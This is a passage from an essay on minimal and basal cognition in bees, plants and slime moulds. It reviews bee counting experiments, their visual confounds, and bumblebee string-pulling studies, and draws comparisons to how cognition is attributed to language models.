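# Minimal cognition in bees, plants and slime moulds, and what the disputes imply for attributing cognition to AI

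## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Minimal cognition is the simplest set of capacities that would justify calling a system cognitive. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what belongs in that set. Much of their disagreement is about whether behaviours like the following count as cognition, and by what standard. A honeybee given two cards flies to the one with more dots. The touch-me-not plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when touched, but stops folding them after enough harmless jolts. A slime mould, a single cell visible to the naked eye, joins two food sources by the shortest route through a maze. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, solves a logic puzzle.

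Different standards for cognition sort the cases differently. If cognition needs neurons, only the bee can qualify. The plant and the slime mould are *aneural*, meaning that they have no neurons, and the "neurons" of a language model are numbers in a computer. If cognition means solving problems, the slime mould and the language model have a stronger claim than the plant. If only a living thing can be cognitive, because only a living thing has to keep itself going, the plant can qualify but the language model cannot. Experiments will not show which standard is right, though they can settle many other questions, such as whether the bee is really responding to number.

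### Four separate claims

Writers on both sides of these disputes tend to conflate four claims about a system: that it behaves adaptively, that it learns, that it is cognitive, and that it is conscious. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence, or no evidence, for the next.

Adaptive behaviour is behaviour that changes with circumstances in a way that serves the system's survival or its goal. Plants show many examples. In *The Principle of Dynamic Holism* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Sims describes potato plants that prime their defences before Colorado potato beetles attack, when they detect volatile chemicals from nearby beetles that nematode worms have preyed on. Sims is willing to call this anticipation, but he adds that calling it cognitively driven takes a further theoretical step. He is right to be careful, because natural selection could have produced the response without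 any individual plant learning it.

Learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the individual's own experience, and it may be a less demanding standard than it seems. In *What Counts As A Mind?*, the historian of science Natalie Lawrence describes a gel containing gold nanoparticles, developed by researchers in Finland. The gel initially melts in response to heat but not light. After the researchers have conditioned it with heat and light, light alone melts it, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. Lawrence concludes that intelligent behaviour, and even learning, may need neither neurons nor software. A sceptic could instead argue that, because a gel is plainly not cognitive, passing a conditioning test cannot be enough to make something cognitive.

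The choice of definition affects whether a system counts as cognitive far more than whether it counts as learning. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, accept a definition so broad that all life qualifies, while philosophers who require a particular kind of representational mental state exclude bacteria by definition. The two sides could agree on every observation of bacteria and still disagree about whether bacteria are cognitive.

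A system is conscious if it experiences anything. Lawrence describes intelligence as what a system can do and consciousness as an internal state of awareness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, likewise treats the intelligence of AI systems and their possible consciousness as separate questions. Even *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales*, which presents a speculative theory, stipulates that "cognition" in a cell or tissue does not mean awareness.

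Still, some authors do cross the line, including Lawrence. She describes a demonstration by Paco Calvo, director of the Minimal Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Murcia, who puts a *Mimosa* under a bell jar with a pad of anaesthetic. An hour later, touching the plant produces neither the folding nor the electrical signal that normally goes with it. Lawrence suggests that anaesthesia might serve as a probe for sentience in systems unlike ourselves. But by her own account, anaesthetics disrupt cell membranes and ion channels, and they stop bacteria from dividing. A plant that uses electrical signals to move would stop moving under such a drug whether or not it had ever been aware of anything.

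The subject here is adaptive behaviour, learning and cognition. Consciousness comes in only where an author argues to it from one of these.

### Learning and representation

*Habituation* is a decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus, caused by something other than fatigue or a dulled sense. Someone who moves into a room with a loud clock notices every tick on the first evening and none by the end of the week. Experimenters have to rule out fatigue and dulled senses because a tired muscle also responds less and less. The usual check is *dishabituation*, in which the experimenter presents a different stimulus and then returns to the original one. If a door slams and the newcomer notices the clock again, dulled hearing was not the reason she had stopped noticing it.

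*Associative learning*, or conditioning, is a change in behaviour caused by pairing two events, or an action and its result. A dog that runs to the door when its lead jingles has learned to associate the sound with a walk. The same dog sits on command because it has been given biscuits for sitting. But an animal that has had a lot of stimulation may become more excitable and react to everything, including the jingle. To rule this out, a careful experimenter compares the trained animals with others that had the same events equally often but never together.

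*Trace conditioning*, a version of the procedure in which the signal ends some time before the reward arrives, matters a good deal in disputes about aneural organisms. Lawrence reports that bees can learn to link a smell to a reward that comes some seconds later, and that experienced bees manage longer gaps than beginners. The animal has to retain something of the signal during the gap, and many researchers regard what it retains as a representation.

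A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. A man who moved his kitchen bin yesterday may still carry a teabag to the old corner this morning, because some state in him stands for the bin's location and is out of date. The bin's shadow also moves with the bin, but it cannot be wrong about where the bin is, so it is not a representation in this sense.

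Psychologists once assumed that flexible behaviour must rest on representations, but robotics did much to weaken that assumption. Lyon and Cheng recount how the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that artificial intelligence had foundered on this idea. Researchers have since shown several times that a simple controller in the right surroundings can behave as if it had an inner map, so behaviour alone is shaky evidence for representation. Trace conditioning is better evidence than most, because the signal is absent during the gap and cannot guide behaviour directly. But a chemical change that fades slowly could bridge a few seconds, and it would still be disputed whether that change represents anything.

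### Two opposite errors

*Anthropomorphism* is reading human mental states into a system without sufficient evidence, as when a person thinks that a chatbot misses him. *Anthropocentrism*, a subtler error, is taking the human case as the standard for what counts as cognition. Sims argues that researchers who require humanlike capacities will miss other forms of cognition, which slip through a "human-shaped net".

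In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) say that people attribute human traits to technology automatically and unconsciously, even when they have advanced technical training. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They see some use in anthropomorphism but worry that it narrows what researchers try.

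The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave psychology a rule against anthropomorphism in the late nineteenth century. Under Morgan's Canon, nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one can fairly explain it. If a bee could pick the card with more dots just by picking the one with more black edge, an experimenter who follows the Canon will not credit it with a sense of number until a test has ruled out that explanation.

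There is no equally famous rule against attributing too little cognition. If anything, tradition also favours attributing less. According to Lyon and Cheng, the principle that no organism has a mental function for which its nervous system is too simple goes back to Lamarck in the early nineteenth century. An experimenter who applies both rules strictly will rarely credit a bee with too much, and will never find cognition in a plant even if it is there. The Canon is also hard to apply to software, because Morgan ranked psychological processes by their place in evolution and development, and it is unclear what "lower" would mean in a program that has no ancestors.

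Critics of anthropomorphism have long said that an AI model can be right for the wrong reasons. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf agree, and add that a model can also fail a test because some incidental feature of the test hides an ability the model has. Further findings can therefore overturn conclusions drawn from either successes or failures.

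Although the errors are called opposites, a single study can contain both. A researcher who gives a language model an exam written for human students makes the anthropomorphic error if he takes a high score to show human understanding, and the anthropocentric error if he takes a low score as proof that the model understands nothing. Ibrahim and Cheng list the use of human benchmarks among the assumptions they want the field to question, and the risk of both errors seems a good reason to question it.

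### Where "minimal cognition" and "basal cognition" come from

The older label came from computer modelling. According to Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern, in *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, it entered general use through Randall Beer, who in 1996 wrote of "minimally cognitive behavior", meaning "the simplest behavior that raises cognitively interesting issues". His example was a robot with an eye, two motors, an arm and a hand, which he suggested could steer by the shapes of objects, shift its attention and perhaps cooperate with other robots of its kind. Beer used very small neural networks to show how little needs to happen inside an agent when its environment helps produce its behaviour, rather than to establish where cognition starts.

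Brancazio and colleagues find that philosophers, modellers and biologists, among others, use the phrase "minimal cognition" for the boundary beyond which chemistry is no longer enough as an explanation, for the basic capacities behind some interesting behaviour, and for the choice of research tools. Their cases range from bacteria to robots. McGivern discusses oil drops that find the shortest path through a maze when there is a suitable chemical gradient, and he suggests that minimal cognition should not be limited to living things.

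Pamela Lyon, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, objects to the label "minimal cognition" in *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?* (2020). She argues that it implies a function at work in organisms alive today is not a fully fledged version of that function, even though nobody has specified what the full version is. She finds this claim strange and perhaps unique in biology.

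Her alternative is "basal cognition". The phrase appeared on one of her slides at a workshop near Vienna in June 2018, and the biologist Michael Levin used it in print the following year. Lyon and Cheng later discovered that William Miller had used it in 2016. It names a research programme that looks for sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms without neurons, as the evolutionary base of animal minds. Lyon, Levin and two colleagues set out the programme in *Reframing cognition* (2021), together with a "toolkit" of capacities that researchers can study more or less one at a time. Lyon and Cheng insist that basal cognition is a method and not a kind of cognition. They propose to study cognition as biologists routinely study other processes, by starting with the simplest organism that has the process and then scaling up. Chris Reid also works this way, and his *Thoughts from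 the forest floor* (2023) reviews the research on slime moulds. He finds it odd to reserve the word "cognition" for the minority of organisms with brains, when every organism has to cope with a changing and dangerous world and stands to gain from storing information about it.

That argument shows that a bacterium and a mouse have similar needs, but not that they meet them in similar ways. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, summarise the sceptics' main complaint that nothing yet proves that "learning" or "memory" in an organism without neurons is even remotely like what cognitive scientists study under those names. They are still fairly sympathetic to the programme. They contrast it with a "definition-first" approach, which fixes a criterion for cognition and then checks what meets it. In their view, that approach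 has mostly produced more criteria. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because nobody can look for memory in a bacterium without some idea of what would count as memory. *Reframing cognition* itself contains a working definition of cognition.

### Why the organisms matter for AI

People judge whether someone else is thinking by face, voice and gesture, and by how much that person resembles them. Plants and slime moulds offer none of these cues. A language model also lacks a face and body. It produces fluent language, which is about the best cue to thinking in a human, but a much weaker one in a model that learned the language from human writing. Observers therefore need another kind of evidence, both for these organisms and for language models.

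Lawrence's essay, published in the magazine Noema in January 2026, connects the two debates. She begins with people who had taken ChatGPT as a romantic partner and felt abandoned when OpenAI replaced the model behind it, and she ends with pea plants. She thinks the same bias makes people readier to consider the feelings of a computer than those of a tree. She is not a neutral party, since she works as science communicator for Calvo's laboratory. She asserts, with little argument, that people have more in common with a bacterium than with a language model, because organisms sense, act and sense again, and so make meaning, while the model only manipulates syntax. But a language model working as an agent also acts and takes in the result when it runs a program and reads the output before its next move. Any difference in kind must lie elsewhere, for instance in the fact that the bacterium can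 die.

Lawrence does not dwell on one limit of the comparison, which is that software shares no ancestry with living things. Much of the case for basal cognition rests on common descent. Evolution tends to keep what works, so a mechanism found in bacteria may be an ancestor, or at least a relative, of one in animals. The experience of designing tests for organisms, and of seeing those tests go wrong, could still carry over to AI.

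Lawrence asks what a meaningful stimulus would be for a pea plant, how anyone would recognise its response, and how one would do either for an artificial system. With a language model, the main difficulty is recognising the response. Posing a question is easy because the experimenter and the model both use language, but an answer that reads like reasoning may come entirely from a near copy of the puzzle in the training data.

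## Do honeybees count?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that honeybees learn, but they disagree about what the bees learn when an experimenter rewards them for landing on the card with more dots. The bees might learn *numerosity*, the number of items in a set, or something that usually varies with it, such as the amount of black on the card. Either cue would lead them to the sugar water.

### Landmarks, blank cards and sums

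The early evidence came from navigation. In the mid-1990s Lars Chittka and Karl Geiger trained bees to fly past a row of landmarks to a feeder, then changed the landmarks. Some bees searched for the feeder according to the number of landmarks they had passed. Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues write in *Counting insects* (2018) that the result was startling at the time because researchers regarded counting as a "higher" function than association. Several teams have since replicated it. One tracked individual bees by radar and found that most went by the distance they had flown, while a clear minority searched near the landmark where the feeder used to be.

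In *Evidence for counting in insects* (2008), Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan tested whether bees could count landmarks without relying on distance. They trained bees to fly down a tunnel and find food after a fixed number of landmarks, and kept changing the spacing so that the distance to the food varied while the number stayed the same. When they removed the food, the bees searched in the right place for numbers up to four, even when the landmarks were of a kind they had never encountered. Skorupski and colleagues regard this as unambiguous evidence that bees can learn numerosity itself. In *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013) reviewed experiments with very different methods and found it striking that the insects so often failed above four.

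In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and her colleagues showed bees pairs of white cards with different numbers of black shapes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one group of ten bees found sugar water at the card with more shapes, another group of ten found it at the card with fewer, and a wrong choice led to bitter quinine. When the experimenters then introduced cards with five shapes, the "more" group scored about 75% and the "fewer" group about 68%, Inverse reported. Science News reported that bees trained to choose fewer shapes chose a blank card over a card with one shape 63% of the time. Their preference for the blank also grew as the number of shapes on the other card rose from one to six. Howard and her colleagues concluded that bees place zero at the bottom of the number scale, and they compared this understanding to that of grey parrots and preschool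 children.

The boldest claim is that bees can add and subtract. In *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019) sent 14 bees through a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance, each bee saw a sample card with blue or yellow shapes. Blue meant "add one" and yellow meant "subtract one", so a bee that had seen two blue squares had to choose the arm with three. Over 100 training choices, accuracy rose from chance to about 80%. Each bee then made ten unrewarded choices in each of four tests, which used new shapes and a new sample number. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the bees chose correctly 64% to 72% of the time in these tests.

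Those scores are modest, but the bees were not guessing. Fourteen bees making ten choices each come to 140 choices per test, and 140 tosses of a fair coin would produce 64% heads less than once in a thousand attempts. (The comparison flatters the result a little, because ten choices by one bee are not as independent as ten tosses.)

In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019), the same team describe how they guarded against shortcuts. After three yellow shapes the right answer was two, and the wrong answer might be one, three or four. A bee that always chose the lower number would fail when the wrong answer was one, and a bee that chose the card most like the sample would fail when it was three. The team had also expected each bee to grasp the rule suddenly, in an "aha!" moment, but the learning curves showed no consistent sign of this and differed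 considerably between bees.

### Why more dots usually means more of everything

All these picture experiments share a difficulty, which simple geometry shows. Suppose one card has two round black dots, each 1 cm across, and another has four. The table gives the total black area and total edge length for the two-dot card and for three versions of the four-dot card, calculated from the formulas for a circle.

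| Card | Width of each dot | Total black area | Total edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dots | 1.00 cm | 1.57 cm² | 6.28 cm |
| Four dots, same size | 1.00 cm | 3.14 cm² | 12.57 cm |
| Four dots, area matched | 0.71 cm | 1.57 cm² | 8.89 cm |
| Four dots, edge matched | 0.50 cm | 0.79 cm² | 6.28 cm |

If all the dots are the same size, a four-dot card has twice as much black and twice as much edge as a two-dot card, so a bee can choose correctly by picking the blacker card. An experimenter can shrink the four dots until the black areas match, but the four-dot card still has 41% more edge. Shrinking the dots further until the edges match leaves the four-dot card with half as much black, and the bee can choose correctly by picking the paler card.

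If a card has *n* round dots of width *d*, the total edge *E* is π*nd* and the total area *A* is π*nd*²/4, so *E*²/*A* equals 4π*n*. Two cards with different numbers of equal round dots must therefore differ in edge, area or both, whatever the size of the dots. Varying the dot size at random during training helps because neither edge nor area is then a reliable guide by itself, but the two together still determine the number exactly. Irregular shapes and mixed sizes weaken this relationship, but they add more things to measure.

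Besides edge and area, the cues include convex hull and spatial frequency. The *convex hull* is the region that a rubber band would enclose if stretched round all the dots, and it tends to grow as dots are added. *Spatial frequency* is how often dark and light alternate across the card, and it is generally higher on a card with many small dots than on one with a few large ones.

MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, measured the cards from the zero experiment. Howard and colleagues had kept the area of black constant, but number still correlated with edge length (0.93), spatial frequency (0.92) and, more weakly, convex hull (0.44). A blank card has no edge, no hull and no alternation of dark and light, so a bee could rank it lowest on any of these measures without any idea of zero.

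The arithmetic experiment is open to the same objection. Its cards also had equal areas of black, so total edge length would generally have risen with number. The controls were designed to rule out shortcuts such as "blue means choose the higher number", but a bee that had learned "blue means choose slightly more edge than the sample" could have passed all of them.

### Bees that chose the wrong number

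MaBouDi and colleagues then asked which cue the bees were using. They trained 20 honeybees in Finland and China on cards from the same set, ten to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer. Training lasted until a bee got eight of ten consecutive choices right, which took about 41 choices on average. Each bee then took three unrewarded tests.

With a new shape, the bees followed their training in 71% of choices, much as Howard's bees had. The experimenters then put two shapes on every card and gave only some cards more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. Bees choosing by number should have had no preference, but in about two-thirds of choices those trained on "more" picked the cards with more edge and those trained on "fewer" picked the cards with less.

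The last test put number in conflict with the other cues. Some cards had three shapes, and others had two shapes with more total edge. To illustrate, three squares with 1 cm sides have 3 cm² of black and 12 cm of edge, while two bars measuring 3 cm by 0.5 cm have the same area but 14 cm of edge. Bees trained to collect sugar from the card with more shapes now mostly landed on the card with fewer. Across both groups, only 37% of choices were consistent with choosing by number.

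MaBouDi and colleagues also built a very small neural network to see how little was needed to produce the earlier results. Seven of its nine neurons responded to different levels of spatial frequency, an eighth combined their signals into a decision, and the ninth signalled reward or punishment and so adjusted the connections. Nothing in the network registered number. After training on Howard's cards, it applied the "more" or "fewer" rule to new shapes and to numbers outside the training range, and it ranked the blank card lowest. The earlier results therefore do not show on their own that the bees were using number.

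The experiment does not show that bees are unable to use number, and MaBouDi and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does. Training had rewarded edge almost as consistently as number, and the bees had no indication of which one the experimenter intended. Such cues also influence people who can count. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Leibovich and Henik trained adults on dot displays where number had little or no correlation with the other cues. Those irrelevant cues still accounted for half of the variation in the adults' responses.

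Some of the same researchers had obtained a better result with bumblebees. They showed each bee ten cards at once, chosen so that its choices would reveal any preference for edge, area, hull, spatial frequency or overall outline. The bumblebees chose by number and showed no such preference. MaBouDi and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, this kind of test and training in which all the cues vary. However, they think that even a bee that passed could have used another shortcut, such as how long it took to look at all the shapes.

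### What a bee's eye can resolve

In a 2020 comment titled "Nothing to dance about", Shaki and Fischer had already criticised three papers by Howard's team. Howard and colleagues replied the same year, presenting their work as part of a "cognitive revolution" in the study of animals. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) answered the spatial frequency objection more specifically in *Stimuli that fit*. Howard and others from the original experiments co-wrote that paper, so they have an interest in defending the results, but their defence is technical and others can check it.

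They argue that the critics measured the cards as a human or a camera would see them. A bee's compound eye picks up coarse patterns and misses fine detail. Earlier analyses left out low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark that bee vision depends on, and this omission may have produced a misleading correlation with number. Straight Arrow News' *New study suggests bees can ‘count,’ but researchers aren’t entirely sure why* describes the method. The team used a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine components, and converted the result into degrees of visual angle, the share of the bee's field of view that something takes up. This angle depends on distance. A dot 0.71 cm wide covers about four degrees from 10 cm away and about two degrees from 20 cm, so detail visible from the landing platform may be invisible from further back.

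According to ScienceAlert, the connection between number and visual detail became much less consistent when the team included only what a bee can see. If that is right, spatial frequency was a poor guide to the correct card, and the nine-neuron network succeeded by using information that a real bee would not have had, which seriously weakens it as a model of the bee.

The wider conclusions are harder to accept. Zanon and colleagues write that their results reflect "true numerosity processing", and a Monash University press statement, *Bees pass the maths test*, says the earlier criticisms "do not hold up". But measuring the cards better does not change the bees' choices in MaBouDi's last test, where bees trained to choose more shapes preferred two shapes to three. Those bees were following something other than number, whether spatial frequency, edge length, the hull or another cue. Zanon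 told Giusti (2026), in *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*, that the bees' choices fit number better than the size, shape or arrangement of the items. That may be true of Howard's experiments, but it does not explain MaBouDi's result.

New behavioural evidence should count for more here than another analysis of old cards. The preprint *A numerical bias in honeybees* (2026) provides some. Researchers trained bees to tell two items from four when number varied with area and edge, or with the convex hull, and then separated the cues in tests. This time the bees relied mainly on number. Some ignored the other cues altogether, while the rest switched between cues and went against number when the cues conflicted.

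Few of MaBouDi's bees are likely to have followed number and ignored other cues, because their scores in the last test lay close together, with a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points across 20 bees. The difference between the two experiments may therefore have more to do with training than with MaBouDi happening to have more bees of the switching type. Bees that always see two against four might learn what four looks like, whereas MaBouDi's bees had to learn a rule about more or fewer that held over several pairs of numbers. This is a guess, which an experiment that varied only the training could test.

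Other bees do not always choose by number either. In *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, Eckert, Bohn and Spaethe (2021) trained wild stingless bees on cards with one or four elements, then offered cards that matched the training card in quantity or in some other feature. Quantity influenced the bees' choices more than shape did, but it had no measurable influence when the alternative was colour or surface area. Together, these experiments suggest that bees can register number but often use another cue when that cue is enough.

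### Counting with four neurons

If bees do register number, the mechanism could be very simple. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, built a four-neuron network that estimates how many items are on a card, provided its input matches what a bee would see while flying over the card and inspecting the items one at a time.

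The bee's flight makes counting easier. A card with three squares presents all three at once, and picking them out as separate objects is a hard problem in vision. A bee flying close to the card sees them one at a time, as its view changes from white to black and back three times. The circuit needs to produce a pulse of activity for each item and keep a running total that rises with each pulse and does not fade before the next. At the end of the scan, an output neuron can compare the total with a threshold and so indicate "more than two" or "fewer than two". A blank card produces no pulses, so the total stays at its lowest value.

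Bumblebees appear to scan in this way. In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (2020), MaBouDi and colleagues filmed them choosing between patterns of two and four items, or one and three. The bees inspected the items one after another, took longer over patterns with more items, and returned to an inspected item less than 1% of the time. A person can recognise three dots as three at a glance, but the bumblebees seemed unable to do this even with small numbers. Zanon, however, told Giusti that the honeybee's number sense is a direct, fast estimate that needs no counting. The two species may differ, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Filming honeybees as they inspect Howard's cards would help to decide.

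Vasas and Chittka tuned their four-neuron network by hand, as Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020) point out in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*. The network therefore shows that a circuit of this size could do the task once it had the right connections, but not how a bee would acquire them in a few dozen visits to a card. Rapp and colleagues looked for a way to learn the connections, and their model used only one neuron.

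If the network scanned each shape once, it would reach a higher total for three squares than for two long bars. But MaBouDi's honeybees trained on "more" preferred the card with fewer shapes. So even if bees have a circuit of this kind, those bees do not seem to have relied on it.

### Does a simple mechanism disqualify the bee?

The four-neuron result can be read as showing that counting needs so few neurons that it is unsurprising an insect can do it. It can also be read as showing that the task doesn't require a concept of number, so success is not evidence of one. Vasas and Chittka accept much of both readings. They call the bee's behaviour counting, but suggest that its elegance may lie in the flight movements and not in concepts such as "more", "less" or "zero". MaBouDi and colleagues, writing about bumblebees, consider a mechanism that adds up visual changes as the bee passes each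 shape, and say that it would not require "a true sense of number".

So one group of researchers can call a mechanism counting while another treats a similar mechanism as an alternative to number. The two groups hardly disagree about the facts. A bee that flies once across each of four squares crosses eight edges, so a circuit that adds up the edges along this path has in effect added up the squares. Measuring the total length of edge on the card is quite different, because long thin shapes can increase that length without any change in number.

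That contrast suggests that whether a network responds to number is a better test of counting than how simple the network is. The nine-neuron network fails this test because its choice will change if the spatial frequency changes while the number stays the same. The four-neuron network's total rises with the number of items. Morgan's Canon, the rule that prefers a lower psychological process to a higher one, gives little help in choosing between them, since the network that tracks number is also the smaller one.

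A critic can fairly reply that a turnstile also adds one for each person who passes, and nobody credits it with a concept of number. But a turnstile cannot use its total to learn to prefer the gate with fewer people, or apply that rule to bicycles. If the experiments hold up, bees can learn to choose either more or fewer items and apply the rule to new shapes. The critic would do better to name a use of number that bees lack than to object that four neurons are too few, because every capacity of a human brain also depends on parts that do not have that capacity. People make the same objection about how a language model adds, citing arithmetic instead of neurons.

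Rafael Núñez, who directs the Embodied Cognition Laboratory at the University of California San Diego, told The Christian Science Monitor that the arithmetic experiment shows bees discriminating between quantities. He calls this "quantical" cognition and says that numerical cognition requires exactness. Scores of 64% to 72% are consistent with an approximate sense of "a bit more than before", but they do not prove his view, because an animal that remembers an exact number can still make mistakes. Zanon told Giusti that he was not claiming mathematics or symbolic counting of the human kind. His position is closer to Núñez's than headlines about bees doing maths suggest, though he and his colleagues do write of "abstract numerical reasoning" in their paper, as quoted in Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math*.

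MaBouDi and colleagues say that researchers must eventually find the neural mechanism behind bees' apparent counting. Recordings from bees' brains might reveal it, but the cells may be hard to find. Bee counting is plausible because it may need only a few neurons, and *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (2021), a review of research across species, warns that the cells involved could be too few to detect. It adds that they might respond to other features as well as number.

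A behavioural test across two senses looks more practical. MaBouDi and colleagues describe monkeys that saw shapes and heard tones in a mixed sequence, then picked the picture whose number of squares matched the total number of shapes and tones. Tones have no edge or area, so only number connected the sequence with the picture. If a bee learned "three" from flashes of light and then chose three puffs of scent over two, its choice would be much harder to explain without counting than a choice to land on a card with three dots.

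## Bumblebees that pull strings and roll balls

The bees in the counting experiments chose between two patterns, which is close to what bees do when they forage among flowers. Natural selection may have equipped them for such tasks. Some researchers therefore prefer tasks that bees don't face when foraging, such as pulling a string or rolling a ball into a hole. No bee can have inherited a routine for these, so a bee that succeeds must have learned something.

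The argument rules out instinct, but it does not show how the bees learned, because trial and error also works on unfamiliar objects. The results of each of the four best-known studies can therefore be explained by a more sophisticated process, such as insight or imitation, or by a simpler one. Lars Chittka, whose experiments with landmarks began the work on counting, co-wrote all four studies.

### Pulling strings

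Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, placed blue artificial flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table. A string ran from each flower past the table's edge. None of 291 bees reached the sugar water in their first five minutes. Two of the 25 bees given a second attempt succeeded, after accidentally moving the string while reaching for the flower.

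The experimenters then trained 40 bees in steps. They covered half of the flower, then three-quarters, then all of it, and finally put it 2 cm under the table. Twenty-three learned to pull the string, taking just over five hours on average. Another 25 bees had no such training but watched from a small transparent cage as a trained bee pulled strings ten times. Fifteen of them (60%) then got the sugar at their next attempt, compared with two (8%) of the bees that had watched nothing.

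On the richer reading, a bee understands that the string is a means of getting the flower. On the leaner one, it tugs at the string, sees the flower come closer and tugs again. A coiled string can distinguish between these readings, because the first tugs only straighten the coil and the flower stays where it is. Alem and colleagues gave coiled strings to 27 bees that had watched demonstrations with straight strings, and all of them failed. This result supports the leaner reading, which Morgan's Canon also favours, and the researchers themselves concluded that the bees had no insight into the task.

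The coiled string may also have been harder to notice or grip, because only 0.5 cm of it stuck out from the table, compared with 2.5 cm in the straight-string training. Three of eight very experienced bees still solved the coiled-string task. They had probably come to associate the string itself with sugar and no longer needed to see the flower move.

The observers do not seem to have imitated the demonstrator. They took about three minutes to get the sugar, compared with 22 seconds for practised bees, which suggests that they had learned where to go but not what to do there. Psychologists call attraction to a place where another animal has been *local enhancement*, and attraction to the kind of object it handled *stimulus enhancement*. To test for these, Alem and colleagues moved the string to a different side of the table. When the string was in its old place, 92% of observers had flown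 straight to it. After the move, only 28.5% went first to the demonstrator's old position, barely more than the 25% expected by chance, and none got the sugar. The researchers give local enhancement the main role, but the bees seem to have needed the string and the place together, since the place alone attracted so few of them.

Fifteen more bees saw a "ghost" demonstration, in which an experimenter outside the arena pulled the flower out with a thin nylon thread. None learned to pull the string. Bees may need to see another bee pull it, or they may pay little attention to a flower that moves by itself. The experimenters could not film where the caged bees were looking, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

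The skill also spread from bee to bee. Alem and colleagues put one trained bee into each of three colonies and let foragers into the arena two at a time. After 150 paired visits, 54 of the 104 foragers could pull strings. None of the foragers in three colonies without a trained bee had learned. In one colony the trained bee died after 58 visits, but the skill kept spreading through bees that had learned from her directly or indirectly. The preprint *Bumblebee string-pulling skill spreads between colonies under open diffusion conditions* reports that the skill can also pass from one colony to another. If culture means a habit that passes between individuals and outlasts its originator, these bees had the beginnings of one. The paired visits do not suggest that the bees had to imitate each other to learn the skill. A newcomer typically first drank from flowers that another bee had pulled out,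 then followed that bee around, and only later began to pull.

### What a bee knows about a string

A bee that understands how strings work should ignore a string that isn't attached to anything. In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave bees a choice between a flower with an attached string and one whose string had a gap. They ran nine experiments with different bees, and all the tests used white strings.

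| Training | Test | Bees choosing the connected string first | Choices over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower without a string | Straight strings | 10 of 21 | No preference |
| White string | Broken string set to one side | 13 of 18 | 76% connected |
| White string | Broken string in line with its flower | 17 of 18 | 79% connected |
| Green string | As above | 7 of 10 | 61% connected |
| Blue string | As above | 14 of 16 | Connected preferred |
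| White string, partly hidden by tape | As above | 10 of 15 | 82% connected |
| White string, joined string and flower hidden throughout | As above | 5 of 10 | Broken preferred |
| White string | Connected string coiled, broken string straight | 11 of 20 | No preference |
| White string | Both strings coiled | 10 of 19 | No preference |

Wen and colleagues think the trained bees succeeded because they had memorised the "lollipop" shape of a flower with a string attached and looked for that shape in the test. Bees that had never seen the lollipop could not pick out the connected string, and neither could bees that knew the lollipop but were shown a coiled string instead. The memory cannot be an exact picture, since the bees still succeeded when the colour changed, but it seems to be a memory of how the flower and string look rather than of what the string does.

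This is good evidence against understanding, though the coil tests are less decisive than they seem. A bee that knew strings must be connected, but whose eyesight was too coarse to trace a coil, would also have chosen at random. Another weakness is that 12 of the 22 trained bees in the hidden-lollipop experiment never pulled a string in the test. The other ten chose the broken string more often than chance, which image matching does not explain. Wen and colleagues rightly caution that bees might still grasp the link between means and end in some other task.

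### What stepwise training does to the novelty argument

Training in small steps weakens the case for flexibility. A bee that has just got sugar from a three-quarters-covered flower needs only a small change in behaviour to get it from a fully covered one. The final performance is unlike anything in nature, but the bee reaches it largely because the experimenter chose steps it could manage. The 15 successful observers are better evidence than the 23 trained bees, because nobody led them through the steps. They already knew that blue flowers held sugar, but they had to find out for themselves how to pull the string.

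The movements are also less novel than the tasks. Alem and colleagues acknowledge that bees pull debris and corpses out of their nests. Pulling something in order to feed is new, and it takes some flexibility, but much less than inventing the movement would.

### Rolling a ball to a goal

In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) dropped stepwise training for the observer bees. To get sugar water, a bee had to move a ball about as big as itself to the centre of a platform. One group of observers watched a trained bee do this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017), the demonstration used three yellow balls, and the experimenters had glued down the two nearest the centre, so the trained bee always moved the farthest one. A second group watched a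 magnet under the platform move the ball, and a third found a ball already at the centre with the sugar water.

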